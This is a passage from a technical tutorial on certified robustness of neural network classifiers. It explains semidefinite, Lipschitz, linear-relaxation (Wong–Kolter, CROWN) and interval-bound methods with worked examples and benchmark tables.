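General-purpose software needed about 10 minutes to solve the semidefinite program for one pair of classes on an MNIST network, and ten classes make 45 pairs. This is too slow to repeat at every training step, so Raghunathan and colleagues switch to the dual, a minimisation problem with the same optimal value.

Choose any vector $c$ with one entry per row of $M$, and let $D = d + n + 1$ be the number of rows. Subtracting $c$ from the diagonal of $M$ and adding it back gives

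$$\langle M, P \rangle = \langle M - \text{diag}(c),\, P \rangle + \sum_i c_i P_{ii} \;\le\; D\, \lambda^+ + \sum_i \max(c_i, 0).$$

Here $\lambda^+$ is the largest eigenvalue of $M - \text{diag}(c)$, or 0 if all the eigenvalues are negative. The first term is at most $\lambda^+$ times the sum of the diagonal of $P$, and that sum is at most $D$. The bound on the second term follows because each $P_{ii}$ lies between 0 and 1.

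The inequality holds for every $c$, so an optimiser that stops early still produces a valid margin bound, although a poor $c$ makes it looser. In the example network, $D = 5$. Setting $c$ to zero gives a largest eigenvalue of $\sqrt{6}$ and an allowed increase of $5\sqrt{6}/4 = 3.06$, which is looser than the spectral bound. With $c = (2,\, 3.42,\, 1.42,\, 1.42,\, 1.42)$, no eigenvalue is positive and the entries of $c$ sum to 9.68. The allowed increase is then 2.42, and the margin bound of −0.08 certifies the point. Checking this certificate requires one eigenvalue computation and does not require solving a semidefinite program.

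During training, gradient descent updates $c$ as extra parameters together with the weights, since the eigenvalue term has a usable gradient. To save time, Raghunathan and colleagues picked one class at random at each step and updated only the nine class pairs that contained it. The certificates from the trained values of $c$ were very close to those from fully solving the semidefinite programs.

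### The MNIST experiment of 2018

The MNIST network that Raghunathan and colleagues trained on the semidefinite bound had 500 hidden units and misclassified 4.2% of the unperturbed test images. At $\epsilon = 0.1$, its error was 15% under PGD and at most 35% under any attack. They compared it with four other networks of the same size, and the semidefinite bound was tighter than the spectral and Frobenius bounds on all five. Penalising the spectral or Frobenius norm during training did little for robustness, and both of the resulting networks had an error above 35% under PGD. An adversarially trained network had a lower error under PGD, 11%, but the semidefinite bound on its error was far higher.

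The result is now mainly of historical interest. The derivation covers only one hidden layer, while Wong and Kolter's linear relaxation, published at about the same time, worked on a deeper convolutional network and left far fewer images uncertified.

### Training on Lipschitz bounds

The product of layer norms is looser, but it works for networks of any depth and costs very little. Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, turned it into a training loss for Euclidean balls. Let $L$ be a Lipschitz constant for the whole vector of scores. A margin is the difference of two scores, and if the score vector moves by a distance $a$, the difference of two of its entries changes by at most $\sqrt{2}\, a$. This gives the margin bound

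$$U_j = m_j(x) + \sqrt{2}\, L\, \epsilon .$$

Their method adds $\sqrt{2} L \epsilon$ to the score of every wrong class and then applies the ordinary loss. With cross-entropy, this is exactly the bound loss of the previous section. The review *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning* (2026) gives a corresponding robustness radius for other norms.

Since $L$ depends on the weights, gradient descent can lower the loss by separating the scores or by making the network less steep. If $\epsilon$ is too large, reducing steepness lowers the loss so much that the network with the lowest loss gives every input the same scores. Computing $L$ adds about as much work as one more image in each training batch.

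Tsuzuku and colleagues also give a tighter version, which computes $L$ only up to the last layer and multiplies it by the length of the difference between the two classes' output weights. In the example network, the first version limits the margin's rise to $2\sqrt{2}$ per unit of Euclidean distance, and the tighter version gives the exact value, 2.

On a conventionally trained MNIST network, they estimated how much each approximation loosens the bound. The computed $L$ was about 40 times the steepest slope they found anywhere. Replacing that global slope with the steepest one near each image would have gained only another 13%. The factor of 40 may be too high, since the search could have missed steeper slopes, but most of the looseness clearly came from multiplying the layer norms.

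Leino, Wang and Fredrikson (2021), in *Globally-Robust Neural Networks*, build the certificate into the classifier. Their GloRo networks have an extra output class that means "not certifiably robust here". Its score is the highest value any rival could effectively reach against the predicted class within the ball. If the extra class does not win, the prediction has a certificate. Training uses ordinary cross-entropy over all the classes, and the extra class is never the right answer. When the network classifies an input correctly, the loss is

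$$\ln\Big(1 + \sum_j e^{m_j} + e^{\max_j U_j}\Big).$$

With two classes, this loss is slightly higher than the bound loss. For the example network and a Euclidean ball of radius 1, it is 0.52 instead of 0.47. With more classes, it can fall below the worst-case cross-entropy, because it uses the raised score only for the most dangerous rival class. But it is at least $\ln 2$ for every input without a certificate, so dividing it by $\ln 2$ still gives an upper bound on the worst-case error.

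A global Lipschitz constant applies the steepest slope anywhere to every input, so the resulting bound can be loose. In the example network, the margin is flat throughout the Euclidean ball of radius 0.5 around $(-1, 0)$, but the global constant of 2 still adds 1 to the bound. Leino and colleagues proved that this looseness need not reduce the number of certificates. If one network's local constants certify a finite set of points, then some classifier certifies the same points with a global constant. Certified points from different classes must be more than $2\epsilon$ apart, so a score that grows steadily with distance from the boundary midway between them can certify them all with its global constant, because its slope is the same everywhere. The theorem does not show that training will find such a classifier.

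In practice, training lowered the constants. Leino and colleagues computed an upper bound of more than ten million on the global constant of a conventionally trained CIFAR-10 network. For a GloRo network, the upper bound was 15.8, and a search found slopes of up to 11.0. The GloRo network had certificates for 58.4% of test images at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, compared with 51.3% for the best earlier method with a deterministic guarantee. Certifying the entire test set took 0.4 seconds, while a later version of Wong and Kolter's method took 42 minutes.

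### Networks with a built-in Lipschitz constant

Most recent work fixes the Lipschitz constant in advance by making every layer 1-Lipschitz, which makes the whole network 1-Lipschitz. The margin bound is then $m_j(x) + \sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$, and training only has to push the margins below $-\sqrt{2}\,\epsilon$, which is −0.20 for a radius of 36/255.

The product of norms is tight only if successive layers stretch the same directions by the maximum amount. Orthogonal matrices ensure this because they preserve the length of every vector. The first layer of the example network is an orthogonal matrix times $\sqrt{2}$, which is why its Euclidean bound was exact. ReLU units loosen the bound because they shrink vectors by mapping negative values to zero, so many of these networks use activations that preserve lengths. One common choice, MinMax, sorts values in pairs.

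In *Lipschitz Thinking*, Brau, Piras and colleagues (2026) describe several ways to keep the matrices orthogonal. Penalising the distance from orthogonality is simple but makes the matrices only approximately orthogonal. A more common approach trains unconstrained parameters and converts them to an orthogonal matrix with a formula, which adds some computation to every training step. A third approach changes the optimiser so that every update keeps the matrix orthogonal.

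BRONet, introduced by Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025) in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing*, takes the second approach. They also changed the loss, arguing that a Lipschitz network has too little capacity to give every image a large margin. Their loss puts less weight on images that are already certified by a comfortable margin, which leaves more capacity for the rest.

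*LipNeXt* (Hu, Hu and Fredrikson, 2026) takes the third approach and has the strongest ImageNet results. Each update multiplies an orthogonal weight matrix by a second matrix that is very nearly orthogonal. Because the updates are small, a few matrix multiplications are enough to compute the second matrix, and a correction after each pass through the data removes the accumulated error. *LipNeXt* also proves that a convolution on a single channel, with wrap-around edges, preserves all lengths only if it does nothing more than shift the image and perhaps flip its sign. The network therefore replaces convolutions with one-position shifts of some channels, and uses the orthogonal matrices to mix channels. Its activation takes the absolute value of some channels and leaves the others unchanged.

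The table gives certified accuracy at a Euclidean radius of 36/255, with ordinary accuracy in brackets. ImageNet has 1,000 classes of photographs, and Tiny-ImageNet is a smaller version. None of these networks trained on extra generated images.

| Network | CIFAR-10 | Tiny-ImageNet | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloRo (2021) | 58.4% (77.0%) | 22.4% (35.5%) | – |
| BRONet (2025) | 70.6% (81.6%) | 29.0% (41.2%) | 37.6% (49.3%) |
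| LipNeXt (2026) | 73.2% (85.0%) | 35.0% (45.5%) | 41.2% (57.0%) |

Part of LipNeXt's lead comes from size. Its CIFAR-10 network has 256 million parameters, compared with 68 million for BRONet's, and a LipNeXt network with 64 million reaches 71.2%, only slightly above BRONet. On ImageNet, LipNeXt has 2 billion parameters, while BRONet reaches 40.7% with 86 million when also trained on generated images. LipNeXt's advantage is clearer at the larger radius of 1, where Hu and colleagues report a certified accuracy of 22.4%, compared with 14.2% for an earlier network, LiResNet. Generated images also help LipNeXt, and a version trained on them with 512 million parameters reaches 81.7% on CIFAR-10.

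These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 colour values, and if a change of Euclidean length 36/255 is spread evenly over them, each value changes by less than one of the 255 brightness steps. An attacker could instead change a single value by 36 steps.

The main alternative to these bounds for Euclidean balls is randomized smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an input and takes a majority vote. *Adversarial Detection for Pre-trained Classifiers via Lipschitz-Margin Analysis with Certification* (2026) describes both approaches as the state of the art for this norm. Smoothing works with any classifier, but its guarantee holds only with high probability and requires many evaluations per input. In a comparison by Leino and colleagues, smoothing certified 64.2% of CIFAR-10 images, more than the GloRo network, but took about ten hours.

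A Lipschitz certificate is valid only if the constant is an upper bound. Many programs estimate the spectral norm by power iteration, which repeatedly applies the matrix and its transpose to a vector and approaches the true value from below. For the diagonal matrix with entries 2 and 1, starting from $(1, 1)$, the first two estimates are 1.58 and 1.96, and the true norm is 2. Stopping early is harmless during training but can produce false certificates when the trained model is certified. Brau and colleagues report that Tobler and colleagues found exploitable errors in the GloRo reference code. In one demonstration, the code certified a model on 98.42% of MNIST test images at a radius of 1.58, although attacks found many adversarial examples within that distance. Brau and colleagues are also concerned that rounding errors could affect the constant in LipNeXt, which trains in low-precision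 arithmetic.

Lipschitz bounds remain much weaker for the maximum norm. Leino and colleagues found that the product of layer norms is loose when every layer uses that norm, and converting from the Euclidean norm introduces the factor $\sqrt{d}$ again. On CIFAR-10, a certificate at a Euclidean radius of 108/255 covers a maximum-norm ball of radius 1.95/255. BRONet provides this certificate for 42.5% of test images, and the largest LipNeXt network, trained with generated images, provides it for 55.8%. In the comparison by Lai and colleagues, a method designed for the maximum norm certifies 62.7% at the slightly larger radius of 2/255, without generated images.

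## Margin bounds from linear relaxations of ReLU units

A bound built from layer norms uses each unit's steepest slope at every input. For the maximum norm, working out which inputs each ReLU unit can receive inside the epsilon-ball usually gives a tighter bound. A unit whose input is never positive there always outputs 0, and a unit whose input is never negative passes that input on unchanged. Both are linear inside the ball, so only the unstable units, whose input can take either sign, need an approximation. Wong and Kolter's training method is based on this observation.

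### One triangle per unstable unit

Suppose the input $z$ of an unstable unit lies between $l$ and $u$, with $l < 0 < u$. The graph of its output $h$ is a bent line that runs flat from $(l, 0)$ to $(0, 0)$ and then rises to $(u, u)$. The relaxation replaces this line with the triangle that has those three points as corners:

$$h \ge 0, \qquad h \ge z, \qquad h \le \frac{u\,(z - l)}{u - l}.$$

The first two inequalities keep $h$ on or above the ReLU graph, and the third keeps it on or below the straight line joining the graph's two ends.

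All three constraints are linear, as are the network's weight layers and, for the maximum norm, the limits on the input. Maximising the margin under these constraints is therefore a linear program, which standard software can solve exactly. Each triangle contains the whole graph of its unit, so the program is a relaxation and its optimum is a margin bound.

In the example network, with centre $(0,0)$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the two unit inputs $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ each range from −2 to 2. The upper line is then $h \le z/2 + 1$, and the linear program is to maximise $h_1 + h_2 - 2.5$ subject to

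$$-1 \le x_1, x_2 \le 1, \qquad \max(0,\, x_1 + x_2) \le h_1 \le \tfrac{x_1 + x_2}{2} + 1, \qquad \max(0,\, x_1 - x_2) \le h_2 \le \tfrac{x_1 - x_2}{2} + 1.$$

Adding the two upper limits gives $h_1 + h_2 \le x_1 + 2$, which is at most 3. The margin bound is $3 - 2.5 = 0.5$, the value used in the earlier example of a robust point without a certificate.

The bound has a slack of 1 because the two units reach their worst cases at different inputs. The triangle touches the real graph at both ends, so it is exact for a unit whose input is 2. The first unit has input 2 at the corner $(1, 1)$, and the second has input 2 at $(1, -1)$. At $(1, 1)$ the second unit's input is 0, where the triangle is tallest, and the relaxation allows an output of 1 although the real output is 0. If the network had only the first unit, the bound would be exact.

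The spectral bound (0.33) and the semidefinite bound (−0.09) from the previous section are tighter than 0.5 on this ball. The linear program is tighter where units are stable. It returns the exact worst-case margin of −2.5 around $(-1, 0)$ with $\epsilon = 0.25$, while the quadratic program over activation slopes gave −2.

The triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the whole graph of a single unit. According to Zhu and colleagues, Salman and colleagues concluded in 2019 that some gap is therefore inherent in verifiers of this type, and called it the convex relaxation barrier. The semidefinite program is not subject to this limit because it also constrains products between different units.

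The optimum of the linear program equals the worst-case margin whenever the real network can produce at least one of the relaxed problem's optimal points. Zhu and colleagues construct a two-input classifier for which even a looser relaxation is exact on a large part of the data, although some units are unstable.

The solver's running time is a bigger obstacle to training. Zhu and colleagues cite measurements in which solving the linear programs took between 34 and 1,523 times as long as computing a closed-form bound. Training would also require differentiating through the solver.

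### The dual as a backward pass

Wong and Kolter avoid the solver by using the dual of the linear program. As with the semidefinite program, the dual is a minimisation problem, and any feasible point gives a valid margin bound. The structure of this dual is so close to ordinary backpropagation that a single backward pass produces a feasible point.

Write $a_1 = x'$ for the input, $z_{i+1} = W_i a_i + b_i$ for what the next layer's units receive, and $a_i = \text{ReLU}(z_i)$ for what they output. The scores are $z_k$. Let $c$ be a vector with 1 for the wrong class, −1 for the correct class and 0 elsewhere, so that the margin is $c^\top z_k$. The backward pass starts from $\nu_k = c$ and computes $\hat\nu_i = W_i^\top \nu_{i+1}$ at each layer. It then multiplies the entry of each hidden unit by a factor:

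$$\nu = \begin{cases} 0 & \text{if the unit is always off,} \\ \hat\nu & \text{if it is always on,} \\ \frac{u}{u - l}\,\hat\nu & \text{if it is unstable and } \hat\nu \ge 0, \\ \alpha\,\hat\nu & \text{if it is unstable and } \hat\nu < 0, \end{cases}$$

where $\alpha$ is any number from 0 to 1, chosen separately for each unit. Backpropagation does the same with factors of 0 and 1 only.

To see why the result is a bound, read $\hat\nu$ as the weight that a unit's output carries in the margin. If the weight is positive, replacing the output with the triangle's upper line can only raise the total. If the weight is negative, the total rises when the output is replaced by something smaller. The line $\alpha z$ is never above the unit's output, since it is at most $z$ when $z$ is positive and at most 0 when $z$ is negative. After these replacements the margin has a linear upper bound in terms of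 the previous layer, and the argument repeats until only the input is left. Collecting the pieces gives

$$U = \hat\nu_1^\top x + \epsilon \lVert \hat\nu_1 \rVert_1 + \sum_{i=1}^{k-1} \nu_{i+1}^\top b_i - \sum_{i=2}^{k-1} \sum_{j \text{ unstable}} l_{ij} \max(\nu_{ij}, 0).$$

In the example network, both hidden units have a weight of 1 and a factor of $2/(2+2) = 0.5$, so $\nu$ is $(0.5, 0.5)$ at the hidden layer. Multiplying this by the transposed first-layer weights gives $\hat\nu_1 = (1, 0)$.

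| Term | Meaning | Value in the example |
|---|---|---|
| $\hat\nu_1^\top x$ | contribution of the unperturbed input | 0 |
| $\epsilon \lVert \hat\nu_1 \rVert_1$ | most that moving the input can add | 1 |
| $\sum \nu_{i+1}^\top b_i$ | biases of all layers | −2.5 |
| $-\sum l_{ij} \max(\nu_{ij}, 0)$ | height of the upper lines at $z = 0$, weighted | 2 |

The total is again 0.5. The last term is never negative because every unstable unit has $l < 0$. If no unit is unstable, the last term is zero and the formula reduces to the exact one for a linear classifier.

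Every choice of the numbers $\alpha$ gives a valid bound, and the best choice gives the optimum of the linear program. Wong and Kolter do not search for it. They set

$$\alpha = \frac{u}{u - l},$$

which is also the slope of the upper line. The factor no longer depends on the sign of $\hat\nu$, so the backward pass becomes a fixed linear map that serves every wrong class. In the example network no weight is negative, and $\alpha$ plays no part.

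The fixed choice replaces the triangle with a parallelogram between two lines of equal slope. Zhu and colleagues describe the relaxed network as a linear network with extra adversaries. One adversary moves the input by up to $\epsilon$, as before. At each unstable unit, another can add between 0 and $-ul/(u-l)$ to that unit's output. In the example, this adds at most 1 per unit, and the bound is the sum of 1 from the input, 2 from the two units and −2.5 from the constant.

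### Building the ranges layer by layer

The backward pass needs $l$ and $u$ for every hidden unit. For a unit in the first hidden layer with weights $w$ and bias $b$, the formula for a linear classifier gives the exact bounds $w \cdot x + b \pm \epsilon \lVert w \rVert_1$.

Wong and Kolter bound the input to each unit in the second hidden layer the same way they bound the margin. The input is a linear function of the first layer's outputs, so the same backward pass gives an upper bound, and a pass with the opposite sign gives a lower bound. The method uses these bounds to set the second layer's factors, then uses those factors to bound the inputs to the third layer, and so on up to the scores.

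Looseness accumulates from layer to layer. Suppose we add a third ReLU unit, with input $h_1 + h_2 - 2.5$, to the example network. Its true input stays between −2.5 and −0.5, so the unit is always off. The linear relaxation gives an upper limit of 0.5. The lower lines $h \ge z/2$ add up to $h_1 + h_2 \ge x_1 \ge -1$, which gives a lower limit of −3.5. The method therefore classes the unit as unstable and allows it an output of up to 0.5, which further loosens the bounds in later layers.

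These intermediate ranges take most of the computing time. A classifier with ten classes has nine margins per input, but it may have thousands of hidden units, and each unit needs an upper and a lower bound. The bias terms take little computation because the map is linear, so sending one vector through the network gives them for a whole layer. Two of the other terms contain absolute values or positive parts, which cannot be summed this way, so the method has to compute every entry of $\hat\nu_1$, and every entry of $\nu$ for the unstable units in each earlier layer, separately for each unit it bounds.

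For a fully connected network with $m$ layers of $n$ units, computing the bounds takes about $m^2 n^3$ operations, while an ordinary prediction takes about $m n^2$. The ratio is $mn$, the number of hidden units, so doubling that number doubles the computation needed for the bounds relative to ordinary training.

One remedy is to take the intermediate ranges from interval arithmetic, which is looser but needs far less computation.

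### CROWN and the choice of the lower line

Wong and Kolter's fixed $\alpha$ keeps the map linear but may not give the tightest bound. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduces CROWN, which bounds each unit's graph between $l$ and $u$ with one line above and one below, which may have different slopes. CROWN then works backwards from the output, as in the dual, using the upper line where the unit's weight is positive and the lower line where it is negative. The result is a linear function of the input, whose maximum over the ball has a closed form.

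The upper line for an unstable ReLU is the same as before. For the lower line $\alpha z$, CROWN picks the slope that leaves the least area between the line and the ReLU graph. To the left of zero the area is $\alpha l^2/2$, and to the right it is $(1 - \alpha) u^2/2$. The sum is linear in $\alpha$, so its minimum lies at one end:

$$\alpha = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } u \ge |l|, \\ 0 & \text{if } u < |l|. \end{cases}$$

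A unit that is mostly on gets the lower bound $h \ge z$, and a unit that is mostly off gets $h \ge 0$. The slope of the bound jumps when $u$ passes $|l|$, which can disturb gradient descent.

The smallest area does not guarantee the smallest margin bound, because the rule is applied to each unit separately, without accounting for the rest of the network. We can see both outcomes by changing the sign of the second hidden unit in the example network, so that the margin is $h_1 - h_2 - 2.5$, and keeping $\epsilon = 1$.

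| Centre of the ball | Range of both unit inputs | Worst-case margin | Bound with equal slopes | Bound with CROWN's rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $(-0.5, 0)$ | −2.5 to 1.5 | −1.00 | −0.81 | −1.00 |
| $(0.5, 0)$ | −1.5 to 2.5 | −0.50 | −0.31 | 0.25 |

In the first ball, CROWN sets the second unit's lower slope to 0 and finds the exact worst case, while equal slopes of 0.375 give a looser bound. In the second, CROWN sets the slope to 1 and fails to certify the ball, while equal slopes of 0.625 certify it. The better bound in each row is also the optimum of the linear program. A verifier with enough time can therefore try several values of $\alpha$ and keep the lowest bound, since all of them are valid.

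On larger networks CROWN's rule did better on average. Zhang and colleagues compared it with Fast-Lin, a method by Weng and colleagues that uses equal slopes and thus the same relaxation as Wong and Kolter's fixed choice. For each of 100 test images, leaving out those that the network misclassified, they searched for the largest radius at which the bound still proved that an attack could not reach a randomly chosen wrong class. The search has to recompute everything at each radius, because $l$ and $u$ depend on $\epsilon$. (In the original example network, the margin bound at radius $\epsilon$ is $3\epsilon - 2.5$, so the certified radius is 0.83, against a true distance of 1.25.)

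| Network | Fast-Lin radius | CROWN radius | Fast-Lin time | CROWN time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 1.5 s | 3.6 s |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 units | 0.0013 | 0.0017 | 9.0 s | 16.7 s |

These are averages for the maximum norm. Across three norms, CROWN's radii were 19% to 26% larger. Zhang and colleagues state that computing time less than doubled, but they measured increases by factors of 2.1 and 2.3 for two of the three norms on MNIST.

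CROWN takes extra time partly because its factors depend on the signs of the weights, which differ from one bounded unit to the next, so a single linear map can no longer be used for all of them. Even the improved MNIST radius is only a tenth of the $\epsilon = 0.1$ at which Wong and Kolter certified most test images. The architectures differ, but training on the bound probably mattered far more than the choice of the lower line.

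CROWN also handles activations other than ReLU. The sigmoid, tanh and arctan functions curve upwards for negative inputs and downwards for positive ones. If the input range lies on one side of zero, one of the two bounding lines joins the endpoints of the curve and the other is a tangent. If the range includes zero, both lines are tangents, each through one endpoint, and a binary search finds where they touch the curve. Zhang and colleagues found that these activations took about 20% more computing time than ReLU. They also note that, for any activation, the bound is tighter if the last layer subtracts one score from the other, because bounding the two scores separately leaves out what they have in common.

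### The first trained networks, and a way to scale them

The table gives Wong and Kolter's full 2018 figures at $\epsilon = 0.1$ for the two MNIST networks mentioned earlier, which have the same architecture.

| Training | Error, unperturbed | Error under PGD | Upper bound on error under any attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| conventional | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| bound loss | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |

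The abstract of Wong and Kolter's published paper gives the error as below 5.8%, which rounds the measured bound down slightly. Training on the bound loss raised the ordinary error by 0.73 percentage points and took about five hours on one graphics card.

They also trained a network on SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers. The paper's results table gives an error of 33.74% under PGD and an upper bound of 40.67%, but its text gives 34.52% and 42.09%. With either pair of figures, the bound is about seven percentage points above the PGD error, compared with less than two on MNIST.

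Larger networks were out of reach because of the cost of the intermediate ranges. In *Scaling provable adversarial defenses*, Wong, Metzen and colleagues (2018) replaced the expensive sums with random estimates. They used the Cauchy distribution, a bell-shaped distribution with very heavy tails. If $r$ is a vector of independent standard Cauchy numbers and $v$ is any fixed vector, then $v \cdot r$ has the distribution of a single standard Cauchy number multiplied by $\lVert v \rVert_1$. The median size of a standard Cauchy number is 1, so

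$$\lVert v \rVert_1 = \text{median of } |v \cdot r|.$$

Sending a handful of random vectors through the linear map and taking the median of the results estimates $\lVert \hat\nu_1 \rVert_1$ for every unit in a layer, without computing the individual entries of $\hat\nu_1$. The term for the unstable units takes one more step. Since $l$ is negative,

$$l \max(\nu, 0) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(l\nu - |l\nu|\big).$$

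The sum of the $l\nu$ terms is linear and needs only one extra vector, and the sum of the $|l\nu|$ terms is another norm that random vectors can estimate. The total computation is then a constant multiple of that of ordinary training. With 10 random vectors, one pass through the training data took less than a minute on a single graphics card.

The random-vector method depends on Wong and Kolter's fixed $\alpha$. With CROWN's rule, the factors change with the sign of each weight, so the random vectors would no longer pass through a single linear map.

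These norm estimates can be too low, so, like those from power iteration, they are suitable for training but not for certificates. A certificate requires the exact sums, but a verifier computes them once per test input instead of at every training step.

Wong and colleagues also derived the dual separately for each type of operation, so that software can assemble the backward pass for networks with skip connections, which carry a layer's output past the next few layers. To certify more inputs, they combined several networks into cascades, although this raised the error on unperturbed inputs. Together, these changes lowered the best upper bound on the error under any attack from 5.8% to 3.1% on MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.1$, and from 80% to 36.4% on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 2/255$. The method still did not scale to networks for ImageNet.

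## Margin bounds from interval arithmetic

Linear relaxations track how each unit depends on the input, which takes up most of their computing time. Interval bound propagation (IBP) instead stores only a lower and an upper limit for each unit and computes the next layer's limits from these. Mirman and colleagues first trained networks on interval bounds in 2018. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues, 2018) showed that a careful training schedule made IBP better than linear relaxations in most of the paper's comparisons.

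### One interval per unit

For the maximum norm, the epsilon-ball is already a product of intervals, with coordinate $i$ running from $x_i - \epsilon$ to $x_i + \epsilon$. IBP then alternates between two steps.

For a weight layer, it is easiest to describe each interval by its centre $\mu$ and its radius $r$, which is half its width. The new values are

$$\mu' = W\mu + b, \qquad r' = |W|\, r,$$

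where $|W|$ is the weight matrix with every entry replaced by its absolute value. This is the formula for a linear classifier with a separate radius for each input in place of $\epsilon$, so for a single output it gives the exact range over the box of inputs.

For a ReLU, the lower and upper limits $l$ and $u$ are more convenient. A ReLU never decreases as its input grows, so the limits of its output are $\text{ReLU}(l)$ and $\text{ReLU}(u)$. The same rule applies to the sigmoid, tanh and every other increasing activation. For a Euclidean ball, the calculation changes only in the first layer, where a unit with weights $w$ gets the radius $\epsilon \lVert w \rVert_2$.

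Each weight layer takes two matrix multiplications, so computing the bounds takes about as long as two ordinary predictions. Gowal and colleagues timed one pass through the MNIST training data for a small network. Ordinary training took 1.5 seconds, IBP 3.5 seconds, PGD training with seven steps 8.5 seconds, and the random-vector method of Wong and colleagues two minutes. IBP needs so little computation that they could also train a network with 1.8 million hidden units on ImageNet, reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. At $\epsilon = 1/255$ this network had certificates for only 6.1% of the images, but a classifier that gives every image the same label would have had them for 0.1%.

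### Where the slack comes from

In the example network, with centre $(0,0)$ and $\epsilon = 1$, the intervals are exact until the last step.

| Quantity | Interval bounds | True range over the square |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1 + x_2$ and $x_1 - x_2$ | −2 to 2 | −2 to 2 |
| $h_1$ and $h_2$ | 0 to 2 | 0 to 2 |
| $h_1 + h_2$ | 0 to 4 | 0 to 2 |
| margin | −2.5 to 1.5 | −2.5 to −0.5 |

The margin bound of 1.5 gives an upper bound of 1.70 on the loss, but the true worst-case loss is 0.474. The error comes from adding the two hidden units. They reach their maximum of 2 at different corners, but interval arithmetic does not account for their dependence on the same inputs. The bound on their sum therefore allows both to equal 2 at once, which no input produces.

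The linear relaxation gave 0.5 because it retains part of this dependence: $x_2$ cancels when we add the upper lines for the two units. Interval arithmetic replaces each line with the number 2 before adding, so $x_2$ can't cancel. The interval bound on the margin at radius $\epsilon$ is $4\epsilon - 2.5$, which certifies the point up to a radius of 0.625. The linear relaxation certifies it up to 0.83, and the true distance is 1.25.

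IBP can be loose even where the network is linear. In the ball around $(0.5, 0)$ with $\epsilon = 0.25$, both units stay on and the worst-case margin is −1. Each unit's output lies between 0 and 1, so IBP gives the bound $2 - 2.5 = -0.5$. In the ball around $(-1, 0)$ with the same radius, both units stay off, so their outputs are 0 and IBP gives the exact worst-case margin, −2.5. This difference between on and off units causes a problem in training, described below.

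Interval bounds can also be tighter than CROWN's. For the modified network with margin $h_1 - h_2 - 2.5$, centre $(0.5, 0)$ and $\epsilon = 1$, CROWN gave a margin bound of 0.25. It used the lower line $h_2 \ge z$, which lets $h_2$ fall to −1.5, even though a ReLU output is never negative. IBP uses $h_2 \ge 0$, which gives a bound of $2.5 - 0 - 2.5 = 0$. Neither bound certifies the point, but the interval bound is closer to the true worst case of −0.5.

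On networks trained with IBP, interval bounds can certify far more images than linear relaxations do. In *Towards Stable and Efficient Training of Verifiably Robust Neural Networks*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2019) trained a four-layer network with IBP on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.3$. Interval bounds failed to certify 10.7% of the test images, compared with 65.3% for CROWN and 97.8% for Wong and Kolter's relaxation.

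Gowal and colleagues checked how loose the interval bounds were after IBP training by running an exact solver with a time limit on each test image. On MNIST at $\epsilon = 0.3$, IBP failed to certify 8.21% of the images, and the solver failed to certify 8.05%. The gap was wider on CIFAR-10 at $\epsilon = 2/255$, with 55.88% for IBP and 49.98% for the solver. Interval bounds are usually far too loose to certify a conventionally trained network, so most of the tightness comes from training. De Palma notes that the loosest relaxations have turned out to work best for training, and the next section explains why.

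### Merging the last layer with the score difference

One way to bound a margin is to compute an interval for each score and subtract the correct score's lower limit from the wrong score's upper limit. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) gives this formula in its description of IBP. The resulting bound is valid, but looser than a bound on the difference itself.

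Suppose the last hidden layer has one unit $h$ with values from 0 to 2, the wrong class's score is $h$, and the correct class's score is $h + 1$. The wrong class's score lies between 0 and 2 and the correct class's between 1 and 3, so bounding the two scores separately gives an upper bound of $2 - 1 = 1$ on the margin. But the actual margin is $h - (h + 1) = -1$ for every value of $h$.

The remedy is to subtract before computing any interval. No ReLU follows the last layer, so each margin is itself a linear function of the last hidden values $a$:

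$$m_j = (w_j - w_y) \cdot a + b_j - b_y,$$

where $w_j$ and $b_j$ are the weights and bias behind score $j$. Applying the weight-layer step to this function gives the margin bound directly. In the one-unit example, the two weights on $h$ cancel and the bound is exactly −1. The merged bound is never looser, because separate intervals allow every combination of scores that the merged layer allows, and usually more. In the example network, merging changes nothing, since the correct score is a constant.

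Gowal and colleagues measured the effect of merging on MNIST with $\epsilon = 0.4$, taking the median of ten training runs. For their smallest network, trained with a softplus surrogate (a smooth relative of the hinge loss), merging reduced the share of uncertified test images from 30.1% to 26.2%. They used merged bounds for testing in both cases, so the whole gain came from training on the tighter bound. With cross-entropy, the share fell less, from 25.7% to 24.9%, and for their largest network it barely changed, from 16.39% to 16.33%. They suggest that larger networks have spare capacity to adapt to a looser bound.

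### Growing epsilon slowly

Training on interval bounds at the full radius from the first step usually fails. Gowal and colleagues therefore start with $\epsilon = 0$, where every interval has zero width and the bound loss equals the ordinary loss. After a warm-up on the ordinary loss, they raise $\epsilon$ linearly to its target, a phase often called ramp-up. Of the 60,000 training steps on MNIST, the warm-up took 2,000 and the ramp-up 10,000. On CIFAR-10, the ramp-up took half of the 100,000 steps.

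Without the ramp-up, none of their MNIST networks learned anything useful at $\epsilon = 0.4$. The best accuracy was 11.35%, which is the share of ones in the test set, so that network probably answered "1" for every image. Giving a constant answer is an easy way to lower the loss when the intervals are wide. If all the weights into the scores are zero, every margin bound is also zero, and the cross-entropy over ten classes is $\ln 10 = 2.30$ for any $\epsilon$. A randomly initialised network with wide intervals can have a much higher bound loss, so shrinking the weights lowers the loss quickly.

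The target radius for training is often larger than the radius used for testing. For MNIST at a test radius of 0.3, Gowal and colleagues got their best result by training up to a radius of 0.4, and for CIFAR-10 they trained with a radius 10% above the test radius. They found that the larger radius helped the networks generalise.

### Moving weight from the clean loss to the bound loss

The second part of the schedule mixes in the ordinary loss at the unperturbed input, which papers call the clean loss:

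$$\kappa\, L\big(f(x), y\big) + (1 - \kappa)\, L(U, y).$$

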